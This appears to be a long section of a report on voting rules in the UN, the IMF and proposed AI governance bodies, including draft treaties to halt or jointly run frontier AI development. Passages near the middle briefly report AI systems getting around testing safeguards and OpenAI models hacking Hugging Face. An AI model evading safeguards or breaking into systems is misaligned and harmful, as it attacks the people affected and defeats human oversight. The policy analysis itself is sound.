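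Votes in the Assembly show how isolated a permanent member can be. In December 2023, four days after the United States vetoed a call for a ceasefire in Gaza, the Assembly voted 153 to 10, with 23 abstentions, for a similar demand. After the United States vetoed Palestinian membership in April 2024, the Assembly voted 143 to 9, with 25 abstentions, to ask the Council to reconsider. Neither vote bound the United States, though the results may have damaged its reputation. Many governments object to American policy on Gaza regardless of the voting rule, so the votes do not measure how many reject the veto itself.

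Proposals to enlarge the Council have made less progress. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan support one another's claims to permanent seats. A group that includes Italy and Pakistan opposes any new permanent seats and would add elected ones instead. African states want two permanent seats with the veto. They oppose the veto in principle, but argue that new permanent members should have it as long as it exists. In September 2024 the United States supported two permanent seats for Africa, but without the veto.

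Later that month the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, in which members promised to treat Africa's lack of representation as a priority. Formal talks among governments began in 2009 and continued after the Pact, but they have not produced an amendment. Any amendment must avoid a veto and also win two thirds of the Assembly, which is hard because the states outside the privileged group disagree about which of them should enter it.

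### Can unequal votes be legitimate?

Critics of the IMF argue that the countries most affected by its decisions often have the least say, which is a stronger objection than the claim that states are equal. *Bridging the democratic deficit*, by Chowla, Oatham and Wren, describes a Fund controlled by rich countries that do not borrow from it, while the poor countries that have to borrow have no voice. A poor country may consent to these terms because it has no other lender, so its consent is weak evidence that the terms are fair. Privileged members can also use their votes to protect their voting power, so an arrangement that suited 1945 can outlast its justification.

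Brookings defends weighted voting as both fair and practical. It argues that giving India and Vanuatu the same vote "defies common sense" and is not democratic, and that the United States, and perhaps China, would not let a system function unless it could block important decisions. It distinguishes weights that follow economic and other measures from the Security Council's fixed list of veto holders. Britain and France are on that list but India and Brazil are not, and any permanent member can block a change to it.

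This defence holds only if the weights change as the world changes, and at the IMF they have changed slowly. Brookings recognises the problem and proposes ending the ad hoc adjustments that let members depart from the formula. But countries that benefit from the present shares would have to agree, including the United States, whose veto gives it a say over how fast other countries' votes grow.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane offer a standard between these positions in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They use legitimacy in the normative sense. The consent of states is not enough for them, partly because many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have no real alternative. But they also think it unrealistic to demand global democracy now. An institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states, and it must meet further conditions:

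- It must not persist in serious injustice, such as violating basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative could clearly improve on at a reasonable cost of transition.
- Its conduct must broadly match its own procedures and declared goals.
- It must give outsiders enough information to judge it, and let them contest its goals and its terms of accountability.

Unequal votes do not automatically fail this test. If powerful states would leave an institution with equal votes, and it would then achieve little, an unequal one may be the best feasible alternative. But if a reform counted as infeasible whenever a privileged state refused it, that state could make its own privilege legitimate simply by refusing. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the state would give up the institution's benefits if it lost some votes. By that standard, the delay of the 2010 package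 is hard to defend, because the package threatened neither the American veto nor, on balance, American money.

The IMF also has difficulty meeting the condition about declared goals. In 2008 it announced that its members would realign quotas and votes every five years, and called the agreement "dynamic, not static". Members agreed on one more realignment, in 2010, and none since. The Security Council has a different weakness, because other states can contest each veto in the debate that follows but cannot change the veto rule unless every permanent member agrees.

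### A double majority for the IMF

Chowla and colleagues propose keeping the weighted votes unchanged and adding a count of countries. Every decision would need the same percentage of the weighted votes and of the member countries. The table applies their rule to the Fund's 191 members.

| Share of votes and members required | Members needed | Members that could block, however few votes they had |
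|---|---|---|
| More than 50 percent | 96 | 96 |
| 70 percent | 134 | 58 |
| 85 percent | 163 | 29 |

The rule would matter most for changes to the cost of borrowing, which need a 70 percent majority. When Chowla and colleagues wrote in 2007, developing countries could block an increase in the interest paid to creditors only if the 48 largest of them acted together. That group had to include China and Saudi Arabia, both creditors that would gain from the increase. With a second count, about 60 borrowing countries could have blocked the increase without China or Saudi Arabia.

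On the Executive Board, each director would also cast one vote for each country they represented. One African director, for example, had 1.39 percent of the weighted votes but represented 24 of the 182 active members, or about 13 percent. At the time, the directors of the seven largest advanced economies needed only the Belgian director's support to pass an ordinary decision. Under the proposal, eight directors from developing countries could have blocked such a decision.

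Chowla and colleagues argue that rich countries could accept this because they would keep their votes and their power to block decisions. But they would lose the power to pass ordinary decisions over the objections of most borrowers, which a creditor might reasonably see as a serious loss. The change would also need an amendment, which the United States could block.

The rule would do little for China, which would gain one country vote in 191. Chowla and colleagues accept that fast-growing economies would remain underrepresented and that the rule would take no account of population. They reply that members could still adjust quotas, and that a less bitter dispute might make this easier. But the rule could also make quotas harder to adjust, because at the 85 percent level, 29 of the smallest members, with about 1 percent of the votes between them, could block an increase that everyone else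 supported.

The authors point out that the 2006 quota increase won over 90 percent of the votes and 87 percent of the members, so it would have passed their test, though it would have met the threshold for members by only a few countries. They see no reason to set the two thresholds differently, although the Fund already does so for amendments. If the three-fifths threshold of members for amendments also applied to quota changes, it would take 77 countries to block one. That would protect small states as a group without letting a handful of them hold up the rest.

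Mixed groups on the Executive Board are another problem. The Canadian director represented 12 countries and would have cast all their country votes as well as their weighted ones, even if most of them disagreed with Canada. Chowla and colleagues suggest that countries could rearrange their groups voluntarily. They also suggest that the board immediately start treating a consensus as reached only when both majorities support a decision. This would not have to wait for an amendment, but it would depend on the goodwill of the directors who stood to lose by it.

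### What publics prefer and what governments do

Surveys can show whether people outside government care about such rules. *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022) reports an experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Participants chose between imagined versions of the UN that varied at random in nine features, including how much authority it had over states and who controlled its decisions. The random variation allowed the researchers to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a design.

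People in these countries widely supported keeping or increasing the UN's authority and giving control to bodies that represent citizens more directly. Their preferences also depended on whether their own country would gain or lose influence. The public therefore seems to care about fairness but also about national advantage, like governments that criticise the veto while asking for one. The experiment cannot show whether people would want their government to disobey a decision made under a rule they disliked. Respondents had nothing at stake when choosing between descriptions, and most people rarely think about how an international council votes.

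Governments may also act differently from their publics. Avoiding IMF loans would be one sign that a government has lost faith in the Fund. After the crises of the late 1990s, Asian countries built up large reserves and began to pool some of them, and several Latin American countries repaid their loans early. Chowla and colleagues connect these moves to a belief that the Fund did not respond to these countries' needs. But governments also wanted to escape its loan conditions, which many would have disliked even with more votes.

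China has continued to finance the Fund in ways that bring it no votes. In October 2025 it accounted for about 11 percent of the money members had agreed to lend under bilateral arrangements, well above its 6.4 percent share of quotas. This suggests that China is still willing to cooperate despite its discontent, although lending also gives it goodwill and informal influence.

Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together hold 14.82 percent of quotas. With one ally the size of Indonesia, they could have withheld consent to the 2023 quota increase until they received a larger share of the votes. All five, and Indonesia, had consented by October 2025. In April 2026 the Group of Twenty-Four, which speaks for developing countries at the Fund, called for the timely completion of the increase, according to the Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*.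 These governments may still think the votes unfair, but they were willing to put more money into the Fund without gaining a larger share of the votes.

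## What the United States, China and other states have accepted on AI, 2023–2026

There are hardly any binding international votes on AI, whereas governments that complain about the IMF want a larger share of votes that already exist. The European Union can adopt AI law for its members by a double majority of states and population, and it used that procedure for its AI Act of 2024, but no wider body has this power.

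The United States and China have so far accepted declarations and talks on AI. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI that 28 countries and the European Union adopted at a summit in Britain. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. None of these texts imposed any obligations, so neither country gave up much by agreeing to them.

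### Lopsided votes at the United Nations

In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to set up a panel of 40 experts to assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and a Global Dialogue where governments can discuss how to govern it. Neither can give orders to a state. The United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, shows that the resolution passed by consensus. The United States could have called for a vote and voted against it, as it did at the same meeting on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, where it cast the only vote against.

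Within three months the United States had begun to vote against UN resolutions on AI. It opposed two on military uses in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament and security, and a third that appointed the members of the new panel.

| Date | Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Military uses of AI (First Committee) | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against |
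| November 2025 | AI in the command of nuclear weapons (First Committee) | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against |
| February 2026 | Appointing the scientific panel (General Assembly) | 117 | 2 | 2 | Against |

The two military resolutions made modest demands. The first encouraged states to work on the challenges of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026. The second urged nuclear-armed states to make sure that humans control the use of their weapons. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States supported a similar version of the first resolution in 2024 but, under a new president, joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing the 2025 version. The American delegation said the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

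Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the panel. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Tunisia abstained, as did Ukraine, which objected to the inclusion of a Russian expert. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the American mission. She called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen its members. She also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

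The UN had chosen the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three of its bodies. Two members are American and two are Chinese. They serve for three years and have no authority over any government, so nobody had asked the United States to cede the power it was refusing to give up. American delegates seem to have been more worried about what such bodies might become.

A veto would answer only part of this objection. It would stop a hostile majority from binding the United States, but it would not satisfy a government that thinks the UN should not deal with AI at all. Some American senators likewise objected to the Seabed Authority itself, not only to its voting rules.

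The votes show why the United States would insist on some protection if an AI body could bind it. The General Assembly leaves out abstentions when it counts, and on that basis supporters had 97, 93 and 98 percent of the votes. Even an 85 percent threshold would not have protected the United States if each state had one vote. If the threshold were 85 percent of all 193 members, abstentions and absences would count against a proposal, so 165 votes would be needed and only the first resolution would have passed. States might vote differently on a text that bound them, and some of those that supported these resolutions probably did so because the resolutions did not bind them.

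### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has founded its own AI organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba, but no major Western democracy. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

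The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members by 9 November, according to the Chinese foreign ministry (Cao and Sun 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, the state news agency). China had just become the first to ratify the agreement creating it. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China (Kazakov 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*).

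The text of the agreement does not appear to be public, so what these countries agreed to is largely unknown. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent organisation of governments, with its seat in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI. It does not mention a council or assembly, a voting rule or a budget. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, but the published decision, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), was a single sentence without the agreement attached.

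The organisation will harmonise technical standards, help different countries' systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a body for communications among post-Soviet states. The Chinese foreign ministry also lists practical help for developing countries. Majority votes on matters like these would be fairly harmless to a large state, much as votes on the IAEA's Board were to the superpowers in 1957. Nothing announced so far would let members limit how China trains its AI models.

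Just before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed body with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. They gave each a score from 0 to 5 for how much of its machinery existed. A body earned one point for publishing its charter, and one more for each of four other things: its own staff, a budget, rules for taking decisions and a settled list of members. The Chinese proposal scored 1, the UN panel and dialogue 3, and the EU's AI Act 5. They also measured what each founding text emphasised:

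orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each item counts for 0, 0.5 or 1, so the result can range from −2 to 3. The AI Act scored −2, the UN panel and dialogue 0, and the Chinese organisation 2. The eight Western and like-minded arrangements all scored 0 or below, and none received full marks for trying to close the gap between rich and poor countries.

Guey and colleagues conclude that the organisation would fill a gap. It is open to any sovereign state, applies no test of political values and puts development first, whereas the Global Partnership on AI ties membership to shared democratic values. The weakness of the comparison is that it sets a declaration of intent beside finished legal texts. Founding statements tend to be broad, as the paper acknowledges, and negotiations or a shortage of money may narrow them later.

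The paper describes the new organisation as a case of dissatisfied states building an institution to contest the rules of existing ones. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a similar case, but the complaint is different. At the IMF, China could point to a share of votes far below its share of the world economy. No global body held binding votes on AI. China and many countries that joined it object instead to who may enter the existing groups and what those groups work on.

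China kept a veto over the largest decisions at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded. Its AI organisation may therefore not decide by consensus, despite China's emphasis on sovereignty.

### A call for an institution that can verify

A different group of states has asked for a body that deals with the most capable models. The leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. The launch version listed 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission. The states included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan. Other leaders could still endorse the statement after the launch, so this count applies only to that day.

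The signatories warn that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models reach certain capability levels.

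This goes further than the UN panel, which only assesses evidence, but it is still far from a binding vote. A body's members may be free to ignore the standards it sets, and a duty to meet when a model crosses a threshold does not determine what the meeting can decide. The leaders may have left this open on purpose, since mentioning votes or vetoes would probably have meant fewer signatures. They also promised only to explore the idea, and none of them represents a country whose companies lead the field.

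The list cuts across the division that Guey and colleagues describe. Kazakhstan's president signed the call two months after his government joined the Chinese organisation, so some states evidently see no need to choose between the two. The call also says that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI.

### American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have made the most progress on AI in talks with each other. Their officials discussed it in Geneva in May 2024 and again in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the September talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

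In public, President Trump spoke rather differently, telling the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Before meeting President Xi on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI where it was and that China took the same position. Some hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026) concludes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the administration's public position and private diplomacy do not fully match.

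At the end of Xi's visit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round of talks in November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the talks are for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither the channel nor the talks commit either government to change what it does.

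It is unclear whether the November round took place as planned. On 11 November the Russian state agency Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), reported that Bessent had said the two countries had launched the dialogue. Six days later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come. It added that the two governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

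Trump and Xi did meet that month, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The American government said they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work, and the United States was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

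A year before Shenzhen, the United States had voted against a UN resolution asking nuclear-armed states for much the same thing, so it seems to have objected more to the forum than to the idea. In talks between two governments, each has a veto even without a written rule, because nothing happens unless both agree. Other countries cannot take part or outvote them.

Holding the talks inside the trade negotiations gives both sides more to bargain with. Looser American controls on advanced chips were among Xi's main requests that week, according to Roytburg. The Soviet Union accepted the Yalta voting formula at the same meeting where it asked for extra UN seats, and a future Chinese concession on AI might also depend on something outside AI. This would make it harder to tell whether a voting rule had influenced China's decision.

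### What the other states ask for

Many countries have had no part in these arrangements. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Only the G7 members took part in all seven initiatives, and 118 states, mainly in the global South, took part in none.

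That figure is a better measure of exclusion than of reluctance, because groups such as the G7 and the OECD decide whom to admit. It also predates the UN panel and the Chinese organisation. But it matters for any voting rule. In a worldwide body with one vote per state and a two-thirds majority, a decision would need 129 votes. The 75 participating states would need at least 54 of the absent ones to pass anything, and any 65 of the absent ones could block a decision.

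When the Assembly created the panel, Iraq's delegate spoke for China and the Group of 77, which represents developing countries at the UN. He asked for the "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance and for help building their capacity. He said the group had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up these priorities. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, put more weight on the panel's scientific independence and on including participants from outside government.

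Developing countries also worry that safety rules might limit their access to AI. When the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, Pakistan's representative said that safety measures should not turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones. Pakistan also wanted humans to keep control over AI, so its objection was to how a safety regime might distribute the technology.

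Company leaders at the same meeting disagreed along similar lines. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reports of incidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, replied in effect that the greater danger was control by a few companies and countries. When OpenAI's models hacked his company that summer, his staff could not use closed American models for defence because of the models' safeguards, so the staff turned to an open Chinese model.

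Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, as Amodei and Altman do in closed ones, but his example still explains why a limit on training could look different from Nairobi or Islamabad than from Washington. Extensive testing and verification are easiest for wealthy companies. If two powers set such limits and kept the most capable systems for themselves, a second chamber for everyone else might not be enough to get other countries to accept the arrangement. India and China joined the Montreal Protocol only once it came with funding, and the demands for capacity and access suggest that many developing countries would want something comparable in an AI agreement.

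### How much present positions reveal

Judging by their statements, the United States appears further than China from accepting a binding vote on AI. American delegates have rejected the idea of international authority over AI in several forums, while China votes with large majorities at the UN and has ratified a treaty. But China has not publicly offered to let other states restrict its developers by vote, and none of the resolutions it supported would have allowed that. It has not yet faced a proposal that would require it to give up much, so the difference between the two countries may be smaller than it looks.

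These positions can also change quickly. The United States reversed its vote on military AI within a year, after an election. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan but joined the much weaker IAEA about ten years later. A serious accident might make the United States or China more willing to accept limits. A clear lead over the other might make either country less willing, because a state that expects to win a race has a better alternative to an agreement.

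Leaders' signatures are also uncertain evidence because a treaty with binding votes would need approval from legislatures, and the United States Senate has still not approved the 1994 seabed agreement.

Terms that burden a government would be better evidence. An American promise to report every serious incident to China, including embarrassing ones, would be stronger evidence than a promise to hold talks. The agreement that founded the Chinese-led organisation would also be useful, if its members publish it. China had unusual freedom to shape that text because no other leading AI power took part, and the voting clause would show whether China asked for a veto even there.

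## Voting rules in proposals for an AI regime led by the United States, with or without China

The leaders who called for an AI institution in September 2026 did not say how it would make decisions, but researchers outside government had already drafted detailed voting rules for such a body. One draft gives the United States and China a veto each. Another gives the United States a majority of the votes and leaves China out of the founding group, and two more would let smaller states outvote both countries. The American government has rejected much weaker bodies than any of these, so the drafts are best seen as options that governments might consider if their views changed.

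### A council of two

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The halt would last until developers can build such systems safely, which could take decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week.

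Article III creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. The Council begins with the United States and China as its only members.

| Decision | What it needs | Can the United States or China stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, policy or the choice of Director-General | Agreement of both | Yes |
| Routine change to a training threshold | A decision of the technical body | Yes, by vetoing it |
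| Emergency change to a threshold | An order from the Director-General | Yes after 30 days, but perhaps not before |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in any member state | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Yes |
| Inspection of a suspected site at short notice | Agreement of both | Yes, even on its own territory |
| Amendment of the treaty | Agreement of both | Yes |

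A routine change by the technical body stands unless the United States or China objects, whereas an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless both approve it. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can make emergency changes to research limits, training thresholds or the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring. One official could therefore bind both countries for a month. Article III does not settle whether either country could use its general veto during that month, or whether the Director-General could reissue a change after it lapsed. The Council can dismiss the Director-General only if both members agree.

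Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without both the United States and China, because most frontier development takes place there, and that fewer members can change the rules faster. They also expect the need for consensus to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It does prevent the Council from relaxing them hastily, but a veto can also stop the Council from tightening a limit that has become too loose. The draft leaves it to the Director-General to fix such a limit, but a single Council member can undo the fix a month later.

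The Council could admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Each new member would gain a veto, which would make decisions harder to reach. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just the first two members.

### Inspecting a member of the Council

The MIRI draft lets a Council member vote in its own case, which the British proposal at Dumbarton Oaks would have barred. If China suspected a hidden data centre in Nevada, the United States could refuse consent to an inspection. It could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, since the Council makes that finding too. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees nuclear inspections, but no state has a veto on that Board.

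Approval of training runs is stricter because both countries' inspectors must sign, so China could refuse a large American run before it began. Once the run was under way, the technical body could order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour, but the United States could presumably veto that order like any of the body's other decisions.

The draft makes up for these gaps by relying less on the Council. The United States and China each run their own verification with their intelligence services, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence can act without a prior vote. It should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but may use sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and a Council member could block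 a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

Scher and colleagues keep the veto over punishment, which Baruch proposed to remove, and leave enforcement to individual states. A superpower would find this much easier to accept than Baruch's rule, but a serious dispute between the United States and China would end up outside the institution, where each would have to judge how much force the other would tolerate.

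### Changing the treaty and leaving it

Article XIV lets the Council amend the treaty by consensus. The Council must send proposed amendments to all members with an explanation, and other members may suggest amendments, but their agreement is not necessary. A conference of all members reviews the treaty every three years but cannot change it. The commentary says amendments need "substantial support from the parties", which does not match the treaty's text. If the Council had only two members, those two governments could rewrite the obligations of every other member. Even the UN Charter requires two thirds of all members to ratify an amendment.

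A state that dislikes an amendment may leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, supervised by the technical body and the Council's members. After leaving, it may still face sanctions or attack if it tries to build superintelligence.

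These exit terms serve the treaty's purpose, because a country that could leave with its data centres intact might use membership to prepare for a race. But they also remove the protection that weak states get from an easy exit in other organisations. The United States and China formally face the same terms but have far more power to resist them. Scher and colleagues suggest that each could install switches in the other's chip clusters that would let it shut them down permanently. This would give each country a physical veto over the other's departure, which no voting rule could provide.

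### The same limits with fifteen votes

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This draft has the same training limits and much of the same wording, but a different voting rule. Its Executive Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have reserved seats but no vetoes, and a conference in which every state has one vote elects the other ten.

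If all 15 members vote, eight can pass an ordinary decision, including an inspection or a change to a training threshold. The ten elected members could therefore outvote all five permanent members with two votes to spare. Choosing a Director-General takes two thirds of the votes, which the ten elected members could also supply alone. The quorum is ten, so if only ten members attended, six could pass an ordinary decision.

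Amendments to the treaty need the acceptance of every member state, although if the Council recommends an amendment, a state that does not respond within 90 days counts as having accepted it. Even Tuvalu could therefore block a change to the treaty's text. Training limits, however, could be tightened over the objection of the United States. The Montreal Protocol similarly has different rules for amendments and adjustments, but it also uses a double majority, which this treaty does not.

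The two drafts show how much the choice of voters changes an otherwise similar treaty. Under the 15-member version, the agency's staff approve medium-sized training runs, and a run may go ahead if they neither reply nor ask for more time within 30 days. The run may not go ahead under the two-member version if either superpower's inspector fails to reply. The larger council would be easier to defend to countries such as Kenya and Indonesia. But the United States and China would have to accept decisions they could not veto about a technology they connect with national security, and the Soviet Union refused similar terms in 1946.

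### Fifty-two percent of the votes

A project led by the United States would need a different voting rule. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a body to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any economically useful task more cheaply than people. Its members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The plan is modelled on Intelsat and, like Intelsat, would start with a temporary agreement. Members would replace that agreement within five years of reaching AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

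The nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the production of advanced chips. Votes follow equity:

- The United States has 52 percent.
- The other eight founders have 15 percent between them.
- Countries that keep to the project's limits, which the plan calls countries in good standing, receive 10 percent, half of it in equal shares and half by population.
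- Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but companies get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. These decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what basic aims developers give it.

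If all 100 percentage points carry votes, a major decision needs 66.67 of them. The United States can block one alone, and the other members can never pass anything against it, because together they have only 48. The founders together have 67, a third of a point more than they need. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares of about 1.9 points each, the loss of any one of them would leave the founders needing votes from other countries. The second test requires six of the nine founders, so any four can block a decision, however few votes they hold.

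Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that other countries can provide most of the benefits of an international project while having a say in relatively few decisions. If the United States controls daily business, it is more likely to join, and the project can move quickly. The alternative, on this view, is an American project in which no other country has a vote. The United States would also share costs and gain foreign talent and a more secure supply of chips. The Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could threaten to withhold them if the United States went ahead alone.

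China may buy shares but cannot be a founder, because Forethought assumes that the United States would refuse. Even if China bought the entire 23 percent on offer, it would have less than the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. To make it easier for China to take part, the plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite Taiwan's importance in chip production. China would still have to accept that its main rival, the United States, could block any decision while China had no veto of its own.

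### When shareholders cannot vote

The 52 percent is a share of equity, and the American share of votes grows as companies buy in. The draft treaty also leaves unclear whether the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes, since it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and many of these countries would not be members. The table shows four possibilities.

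| Who buys the 23 percent | Does the reserved 10 percent vote? | Total votes | American share of votes | Further votes the United States needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0 percent | 14.7 |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8 percent | 8 |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5 percent | None |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6 percent | None |

The United States alone has two thirds of the votes once the total number of votes falls to 78. This happens when companies own 22 of the 23 points if the reserved shares vote, or 12 if they don't. It could also happen on the first day, before anyone has bought the shares on offer, unless the project counted unsold shares as votes.

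If heavy investment by companies left the United States with two thirds of the votes, the only check on it would be the requirement that six founders agree, which means it would need five of the other eight. That requirement appears in Forethought's summary of the plan but not in the attached draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. Because the draft treaty counts amendments as major decisions, the United States could then amend it alone, including the rule that limits its power.

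Intelsat's rule, which required 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share of the votes, would avoid this problem. If the United States held 67.5 percent, a decision would need 80 percent, so the United States would still need partners. Counting votes as a share of all equity would also fix the problem, and neither change would alter the plan's basic bargain.

The plan also has physical safeguards. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If one leader could use a switch alone, each founder would in effect have a veto, which the voting rule does not give it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*,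 a newsletter version of the plan, acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might not accept this. It suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

### Weighted votes in three tiers

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a body linked to the UN that would enforce a worldwide ban on unauthorised AGI development and coordinate its own research. Its General Assembly would include companies and civil society groups as well as states.

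Countries with advanced AI would have 100 votes each, plus extra votes for their technological contributions. Countries in a second tier would have 50 each, plus extra votes for population, and those in a third tier would have 25 each. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes. Critical decisions would need two thirds of all votes.

Christoph's report does not give the number of countries in each tier or a formula for the extra votes, so who would control the Assembly depends on assumptions about both. Suppose there are 10 countries in the first tier, 50 in the second and 130 in the third. The basic votes total 6,950, including the 200 for companies and civil society, and a critical decision needs 4,634. The lower two tiers have 5,750, enough to pass it without any leading AI country. The United States and China together have 200, or 2.9 percent. To block a decision as a pair,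 each would need almost 1,600 extra votes, about 16 times its basic allowance, even if nobody else received any. Leading states would therefore depend almost entirely on the extra votes for protection.

Another rule bars any member or coalition from exercising more than 40 percent of the voting power. This limit would still allow a de facto veto, because slightly more than a third of the votes can block a critical decision. By "coalition", Christoph presumably means an organised bloc, since nothing could ever pass if the word covered any group of members voting the same way. Members would then have to decide when countries that often agree have become a bloc.

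An Executive Council of leading AI nations, company leaders and rotating members would run the organisation by qualified majority, without vetoes, to avoid deadlock. Yet the proposal's section on emergencies describes a two-thirds vote as an exception to the Council's "usual consensus requirement". Under consensus, any member, including a company's representative, could block ordinary decisions, so leading states would be much better protected against decisions they oppose than under a qualified majority.

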